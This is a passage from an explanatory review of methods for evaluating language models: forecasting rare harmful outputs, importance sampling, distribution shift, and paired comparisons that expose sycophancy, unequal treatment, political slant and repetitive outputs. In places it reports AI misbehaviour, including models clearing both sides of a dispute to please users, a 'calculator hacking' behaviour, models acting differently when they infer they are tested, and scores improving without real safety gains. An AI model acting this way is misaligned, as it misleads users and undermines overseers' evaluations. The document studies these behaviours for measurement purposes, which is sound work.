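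Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which can be tiny even if the model would readily give the same information in other words. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The forecasts were off by an average factor of only about 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten). The researchers expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but their longest forecasts covered a factor of about 1,000.

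*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) states two assumptions on which the forecast depends. The line has to stay straight beyond the test data, and the test has to include the kinds of input that will be riskiest in use. In one of the paper's experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A random test set of 44 prompts would contain no such attack 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts would contain at least one 94% of the time. When the test set contains no attacks, the line describes only the ordinary prompts and the forecast is too low.

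This can also happen with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took chatbot users' messages that had been marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they picked because the error was large, an eightfold extrapolation from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

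To fix this, the researchers train the model until its risks follow the line. On the toxic prompts, a light version of this training cut the forecast's squared error to about a third of its original value. The researchers warn that, as with training on rubrics, the model may improve its score without becoming safer.

### Measuring small risks with fewer samples

The first step of the forecast is expensive, because estimating a failure probability of one in 10,000 by ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of responses to a single question. Angell and colleagues, whose paper appeared in April 2026, reduce this cost by applying importance sampling to responses instead of inputs:

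1. Make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, which makes harmful responses more likely.
2. Sample responses from the unsafe version and have a judge mark the harmful ones.
3. Weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of responses.

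Suppose that, when asked a certain question, the original chatbot recommends ibuprofen in one reply in 10,000 and the unsafe version does so in one in five. In 500 replies, the original would probably produce no failures, while the unsafe version would produce about 100. If the original is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of those 100 replies, its estimated failure rate is 100 × (1 ÷ 2,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000.

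In practice the weights vary, and a few large ones can dominate the estimate. The researchers limit their influence by blending the unsafe version with the original, or by switching to the original after the first few words. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

On the same 313 requests, the method used 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling and produced matching estimates. That comparison supports the method for probabilities down to roughly one in 10,000, since the ordinary estimates used 10,000 responses per request. Some published estimates are far smaller, and one is five in a trillion. No one could check such a figure by sampling, and the researchers excluded requests with no observed failures from the comparison.

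The method needs access to the model's weights, and the tests covered single replies from models that do not reason before answering. The method also relies on the unsafe version producing the same kinds of failure as the original. If the original occasionally gives a wrong dose and the unsafe version almost never does, a few hundred samples will probably miss the problem and the estimate will be too low. The estimate would also be too low if the judge overlooked wrong doses.

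Developers can also estimate the probability of rare failures without access to a model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does this by raising a severity threshold in steps. About a tenth of the prompts that pass one threshold also pass the next, so four steps reach one prompt in 10,000. The study measured overlong and repetitive responses, which are easier to place on a scale than dangerous medical advice, and its probabilities apply only to the reference distribution of prompts it used.

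### Inputs outside the sampled population

Every estimate so far describes the population the test inputs came from. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives a short proof that finding no failures in a test places no limit on the failure rate in other populations. Suppose a model fails on every input of one kind and on no others. If that kind is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all real use, the test will probably show no failures, but the model will nearly always fail in practice. A larger sample from the same population cannot rule this out, so the developer has to argue separately that the test inputs resemble those in real use.

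Ordinary changes in use can greatly change how often a model fails. Suppose a chatbot always gives bad advice when a parent asks about twins born prematurely, and one question in 100,000 is of this kind. That causes ten failures in a million uses. If a clinic for premature babies adopts the chatbot and these questions rise to 2% of uses, there will be 20,000 failures in a million, although the model has not changed.

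Small changes in wording can matter as much as a new group of users. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful response was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 paraphrases. The first figure is too small to verify, but a test with only the original wording would have made the request look safe.

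The researchers also used risks measured on 30% of the paraphrases to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions were close. But they split the paraphrases at random, so both parts contained versions of the same requests. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests, but the researchers didn't test forecasts for new subjects.

Some failures depend on a condition that the test never includes. If the chatbot misreads doses only in photographs of medicine bottles, a test of typed questions will miss those errors at any sample size. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) points out that a model may also behave differently when it infers that it is being tested.

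A 2026 OpenAI study took its test inputs from past ChatGPT conversations. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and graded that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They set a detection threshold of about 0.003% for new kinds of misaligned behaviour. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that low takes about 100,000 replies with no such behaviour, even if the grader misses nothing.

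For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error was for a behaviour the researchers call calculator hacking, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and later found in 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as different tools for the model to use. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so changes in what users asked mattered less.

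Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It was more useful where behaviour had changed: its error was smaller in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by at least half. The simulation left out conversations with file attachments and those from business customers, so its forecasts do not cover failures specific to those uses.

### Covering more prompts with the same budget

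When a developer can collect only a few hundred responses, spreading them over many kinds of prompt usually gives a better estimate than collecting them all from one. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, May 2026) measured how much better. The researchers put each of 200 statements containing stereotypes into 401 prompt templates, which varied the task, the role given to the model, the perspective, the tone and the wording. Eight models responded to every prompt, giving 641,600 responses in total.

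They then simulated smaller tests by drawing 200 responses per model and comparing the resulting bias score with the average over 360 of the templates. The results over 10,000 simulated tests were:

| How the 200 responses were chosen | Average error, in percentage points | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template for all 200 statements | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| Random combinations of template and statement | 1.86 | 4.8% |
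| Spread evenly over 18 kinds of prompt | 1.75 | 5.5% |

With one template, any effect of that template shifts all 200 responses in the same direction, so it doesn't average out. Using four kinds of prompt instead of one cut the error to 6.28 points, and using nine cut it to 3.80. Random selection removed most of the error, and planning the spread reduced it only a little further.

Changing only the wording had a smaller effect. When Gan and colleagues asked the same thing in three different ways, the models changed their answer on 10.5% of statements, compared with 6.3% when given an identical prompt three times. Most of the benefit of broad coverage therefore probably came from varying the task, role, perspective and tone.

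The error is the distance from the benchmark's own average, which gives every kind of prompt equal weight, whatever its share of real use. Gan and colleagues also measured a common behaviour. For a rare failure, coverage helps mainly by making the test more likely to include an input that triggers it. If 1% of parents use a phrase that always leads the chatbot to recommend ibuprofen, 200 randomly chosen questions from real parents have an 87% chance of including the phrase at least once. A test that puts 200 different symptoms into one standard sentence without the phrase would miss the failure.

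## Behaviour that shows only when outputs are compared

A model can give 200 clear, well-argued answers and still contradict itself on half of the questions. Someone who reads each answer in isolation cannot notice this, because the contradictions are between answers.

### Three models and 100 disputes

Suppose 100 pairs of people have fallen out. In one pair, the flatmates Ana and Ben disagree about who should pay for a broken lamp. Each person tells a chatbot their side in a separate conversation and asks who is right. Three models answer all 200 messages:

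- Model A always sides with the narrator, the person telling the story.
- Model B always picks the same person in a dispute, whoever is telling the story.
- Model C picks a person at random and then argues for that choice.

All 200 answers from each model could be polite, clear and well reasoned, so all three models could get full marks on a rubric for clarity and reasoning. Adding the criterion "sides with the narrator" would expose model A, which meets it every time. It would not separate B from C. Model B sides with exactly one of the two narrators in each dispute, so it meets the criterion in 100 of its 200 answers, and model C meets it in about 100. The difference appears only when an evaluator matches the two answers about each dispute:

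| Model | Sides with the narrator | Disputes where both people are told they are right | Both told they are wrong | Same person picked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| C | About 50% | About 25 | About 25 | About 50 |

Model B's answers never contradict each other, while model C's do in about half of the disputes. Model B's answers could still be wrong, since it might always pick the person whose name comes first in the alphabet.

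### Equal rates and different pairs

The table's last three columns describe a joint distribution, which is how often each combination of answers occurs. Many joint distributions can produce the same rate for single answers. Let p be the share of disputes in which a model sides with the first person when that person tells the story, q the same share for the second person, and b the share in which it sides with both. The model blames both people in 1 − p − q + b of the disputes, so

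share of disputes with a contradiction = 1 − p − q + 2b

If p and q are both 50%, b can be anything from 0 to 50%, and the share of contradictions can be anything from 0 to 100%. For example, a model could tell both people they are right in 50 disputes and tell both they are wrong in the other 50. It would side with the narrator half of the time, like model B, but contradict itself in every dispute.

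Extreme rates are more informative. If a model sides with the narrator 90% of the time whichever person is telling the story, it must side with both people in at least 80% of disputes. If the rate is near 50%, it may rarely or never side with both.

One answer to each message is enough to estimate how often a model contradicts itself across many disputes, but finding out why takes repeated sampling in fresh conversations. If Ana sends her message 20 times, model C will side with her about ten times. A model that sides with whoever writes more politely would give her the same verdict nearly every time, and if Ben is just as polite, it would contradict itself in the same way on every repetition.

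Which outputs to compare, and what a good model should do, depend on the property:

| Property | Outputs to compare | What a good model does |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Replies to opposing sides of one dispute or opinion | Gives verdicts that can both be true |
| Unequal treatment | Replies to one request from different people | Gives equally good help unless the difference is relevant |
| Political slant | Replies to matching requests from opposing camps | Helps both with similar care |
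| Lack of variety | Many replies to one open-ended request | Varies as much as the task calls for |

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is flattering the user or agreeing with them excessively. A single reply is rarely enough to prove it, because the user may be right, or the model might have given the same answer regardless of the user's view.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, June 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, for sycophancy on 25 topics. For each topic, a user stated an opinion in some conversations and the opposite opinion in others, and asked whether the model agreed. Buchan collected 20 replies to each opinion. On seven topics, including cats against dogs and tea against coffee, the model agreed with each opinion more than 60% of the time, and its average agreement was 93.2%.

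The model also agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies. It rejected the reverse opinion about as often, so it had a stable preference for books. A test with only the first opinion would have counted its agreement as sycophancy.

Testing both sides also revealed a side effect of a possible remedy. Buchan changed the model's internal activations in a direction that makes disagreement more likely. Agreement on the seven sycophantic topics fell by 89%, but agreement with correct factual statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, by 14%. A test with only false statements would have missed the second drop, because the model already rejected almost all of them. The prompt asked the model to answer as a friend in a casual conversation, which may have encouraged agreement. Results from one small model are also weak evidence of how often current models behave this way.

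Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, used a design close to the 100 disputes. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had cleared the narrator in each case. GPT-4o then retold each story from the other person's side, and 11 models judged both versions, with only two verdicts allowed. The score is the share of pairs in which a model clears both narrators:

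score = (1 ÷ n) × Σ s(original) × s(retold)

Here n is the number of pairs, and s is 1 if the model clears the narrator and 0 if it does not. The product is 1 only when the model clears both narrators in a pair, so the score measures b directly. The score averaged 48% and ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B.

A low score does not show that a model applies a consistent standard. A model that chose each verdict by coin toss would score 25%, and one that blamed every narrator would get the best possible score, 0%, while contradicting itself in every dispute. Reporting all four combinations of verdicts, as in the table for models A, B and C, would reveal both problems.

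The two versions of a story also have to describe the same events. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details. If the new version leaves out the worst thing its narrator did, a model can reasonably clear both people. Using only the faithful versions lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. Wang's audit was a five-week course project, so the size of the effect needs confirmation. The same fault could affect any test in which a model writes half of each pair.

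In November 2026, Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test with 1,000 of these pairs on newer models. They reached each model both through its API, the interface that developers and most researchers use, and through its public chat website. The share of pairs in which the model cleared both narrators was:

| Model | API | Chat website |
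|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Three of the four models cleared both people far more often on the website than through the API, so API tests would have understated how often ordinary users of those models encounter this behaviour. DeepSeek cleared both less often on the website, which could mean that it judged more consistently there, or only that it blamed both people more often.

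Klem and Peters sent every message to the websites three times. For 91.4% of pairs, the model cleared both narrators either all three times or never. A model that decided by coin toss would do this for only 44% of pairs, so most of the contradictions were stable features of how the models judged those disputes.

Because the verdicts were single words, a program could compare them without an LLM judge. The same study used GPT-4o to label longer replies for three other kinds of sycophancy, such as accepting the user's framing without question. When two human annotators agreed, GPT-4o matched them only 64% to 73% of the time. Requiring a one-word verdict avoids these labelling errors, but a model might treat both people more fairly, or less fairly, when it can explain its verdict.

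### Unequal treatment by name or group

If an evaluator collects real conversations and finds that a chatbot gave mothers and fathers different advice, this does not prove that it treats them differently, because the two groups may have asked about different symptoms. In that case, even a fair chatbot would give them different advice on average.

A matched design removes that difference by sending each question twice, changing only who is asking. Suppose an evaluator does this with 400 questions about feverish babies and labels each reply by whether it tells the parent to go to hospital at once:

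| | Father told to go at once | Father not told to go at once |
|---|---|---|
| Mother told to go at once | 152 | 40 |
| Mother not told to go at once | 8 | 200 |

The model sends 192 mothers (48%) and 160 fathers (40%) to hospital, a difference of 8 percentage points. If the two samples were unrelated, the 95% interval would run from about 1 to 15 points. Matching narrows it to between 5 and 11 points.

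When sending both versions of a question is impractical, the evaluator can randomly present each question as coming from either a mother or a father. The two groups of questions will be similar on average, so a large difference in advice probably comes from the parent's role. The evaluator can then measure the average difference but cannot tell for which questions the parent's role changed the advice.

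Equal averages can hide such changes. If the 40 and the 8 in the table were both 24, the model would recommend hospital to 44% of mothers and 44% of fathers, but its advice would still differ on 48 questions. The model might be more cautious with mothers about breathing problems and with fathers about rashes. Its advice might also vary at random. The evaluator can check by sending the mother's version of every question twice. If about 48 of the 400 identical pairs also get different advice, random variation is enough to explain the result.

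Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, turn this check into a formal test for a single prompt:

1. Sample the same number of replies to the original prompt and to the altered one.
2. Measure how similar the original replies are to each other, and how similar they are to the altered replies.
3. Calculate how far these two sets of similarities differ.
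4. Shuffle all the replies between the two groups many times and repeat the calculation after each shuffle.

If the change to the prompt has no effect, the real grouping should look like one of the shuffled ones. The p-value is

p = (1 + shuffles with a difference at least as large) ÷ (1 + all shuffles)

If 9 of 999 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, p is 0.01. A small p-value shows that the replies changed, but the change may be harmless, such as addressing the user as "Mum". A general similarity measure may also score "see a doctor today" and "go to hospital now" as nearly the same. Labelling each reply for the advice that matters and comparing the labels is a more direct test of whether that advice changed.

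Tests that use names to signal sex or ethnicity need several names for each group, because a name can also suggest age and social class. With only one name per group, a difference in outputs might come from the particular names rather than the group. Sycophancy can also vary with the user's group. Klem and Peters cite a 2026 study in which models were especially sycophantic towards users presented as Hispanic.

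### Political even-handedness

A persuasive essay for one party's health policy can meet every criterion for accuracy, evidence and style. If the same model gives the other party's supporters only a few bullet points, the slant shows only when the two replies are compared.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that compares a model's replies to matching requests from opposing viewpoints. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the two replies in each pair together, comparing their depth, engagement with the request and strength of evidence. The share of even-handed pairs was 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic warns that differences in set-up may affect these results. For instance, Claude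 had its usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the grader, was also one of the models tested, so Anthropic checked its verdicts with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar test. But two graders who each called 90% of pairs even-handed would agree on 82% by chance alone. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The graders differed most on Llama 4, so how far it trailed the other models is less certain than its last place.

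Anthropic also counted refusals and found that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% of requests. The overall rate would be the same whether the model refused 5% of requests from each side or 10% from one side and none from the other. Evaluators therefore need to report refusals separately for each side.

For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wordings that range from liberal to conservative, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models*. It looked for five kinds of bias, including dismissing the user's view and presenting political opinions as the model's own. A grader can often find these faults in a single reply, but has to compare replies to the different wordings to learn whether a model dismisses conservatives more often than liberals.

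OpenAI also found bias in fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses, which suggests that open bias is rare. But real conversations do not come in matched pairs, so the evaluation could miss it if ChatGPT wrote slightly better essays for one side, because each essay could still look unbiased on its own.

Equal treatment is a sensible goal only when both sides deserve it. Llama correctly agreed that the Earth is round and rejected the claim that it is flat. Whoever writes the pairs therefore has to decide which questions are open to reasonable disagreement, and that decision can introduce bias.

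### Lack of variety

In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess. It consistently named Zeus, which was correct every time. The repetition matters little to someone who asks once, but it is a problem for a teacher who wants 30 different examples for a class.

To measure variety, an evaluator has to decide what should vary. Reif and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had asked a language model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots differed, but the boy was always Joe and the dog was always Fido. An evaluator who counted only distinct plots would rate these stories as varied and miss the repeated names.

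Once each reply has a label, the evaluator can calculate an effective number of ideas from the share p of replies with each label:

effective number = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

The effective number of ideas is 10 when ten ideas are equally common and 1 when there is only one. If a model writes 100 bedtime stories, 80 about dragons and 20 about lost dogs, its effective number is 1.6. If another model writes 80 about dragons and 20 on different subjects, each used once, its effective number is 3.0. The chance that two randomly chosen stories share a subject is similar for both models, about 68% and 64%, but the second model would serve a parent who wants something other than dragons much better. It helps to report the share of the most common idea, which is 80% for both models, alongside the effective number.

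Researchers often measure how similar texts are without labelling them. In *Artificial Hivemind* (October 2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues did this for 25 models and 100 open-ended requests, with 50 replies from each model to each request. They converted every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar replies score close to 1. Replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page word for word.

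In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argued that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two replies to the same request share a topic and usually a format, even if their ideas differ. Using replies from 43 of the original models, the researchers measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". They sorted the ideas once by clustering the embeddings and once by having a language model read the text:

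| Pairs of replies | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | About 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (language model's labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt and model, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | – | 61% |

The last row comes from a run with settings meant to increase variety. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured therefore comes from answering the same prompt. The pairs in their study still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Some gap was inevitable, because the comparison group excludes every pair that repeats an idea. The gap is evidence that models repeat ideas, but not that they do so more than people would.

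Answering that question requires human replies to the same prompts, which neither team has. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The lack of a human baseline matters for their main example, metaphors about time, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

The two teams also disagree about how those metaphors cluster. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the original paper as saying that the replies form "just two primary clusters", rivers and weavers. One version of the paper makes a weaker claim, describing two visible regions in a two-dimensional plot. When the critics had a language model label 2,150 of the original replies, it found that 90.2% used a river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. These figures undermine the claim of two clusters, but they still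 show little variety, since about nine in ten replies use the same image. When the critics tested newer models on 12 topics, time was also among the least varied.

Variety also depends on the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts that asked for startling imagery or told the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among replies with an identifiable idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, but that increase could be due to chance.

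### Labelling replies first or reading them together

A rubric is still useful for these properties, because a grader can label each reply separately and a program can then compare the labels. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) did this in *SyPS*, giving nine open models the same situations in eight framings, including a neutral one, one from a distressed user and one that asks for reassurance. Each reply received a yes/no label for sycophancy, and the sensitivity score was the share of the 28 possible pairs of replies whose labels differed.

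If a model is sycophantic in four of the eight framings, its behaviour differs in 16 of the 28 pairs of framings and the score is 0.57. A model that is sycophantic in every framing scores 0, as does one that never is, so Huang and colleagues also report the rate under the neutral framing. A model that was sycophantic at random half the time would average 0.5, which means a high score alone could reflect randomness. But requests for reassurance and signs of distress often increased sycophancy, while instructions to judge independently tended to reduce it, and random variation would not produce that pattern.

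Mistakes in single labels can look like contradictions. Suppose a judge reads model B's 200 answers and misidentifies the person the model sided with in a random 5% of them. Model B still appears to side with the narrator about half of the time, but it now appears to contradict itself in 9.5% of disputes, because one wrong label makes a consistent pair of answers look inconsistent. Unequal error rates can also create a false difference between groups, as they can between models.

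A grader who reads the replies together can notice patterns that no criterion covers. Reif and colleagues asked a model for short biographies of invented historical figures, and most of the characters were called Elara. No one would think to write a criterion about that name before seeing the set. Reading replies together also helps a grader assess qualities that are easier to compare than to score, such as whether two political essays make equally strong arguments.

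How a set of outputs is presented affects what people notice. Reif and colleagues tested a diagram that merges the wording the outputs share and branches where they differ. When judging which of two sets was more varied, people were 12 percentage points more accurate with the diagram than with a plain list. With the list, they were about 6 points more accurate on detailed questions about one set, such as which name was most common, and 10 points more accurate at spotting specific differences between two sets.

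Comparing outputs can reveal unequal treatment only on the prompts that someone chose to include. A grader also can't tell from one reply to a mother and one to a father whether the parent's role caused the difference, because two replies to the same mother might differ just as much. A grader who knows the purpose of the test may also find unfairness because they are looking for it. One safeguard is to mix in pairs where both replies answer the same version of the question, without telling the grader which pairs these are. If the grader reports unequal treatment in 14% of the mother–father pairs and 10% of the same-version pairs, only the extra 4 points are evidence that the model treats the parents differently.
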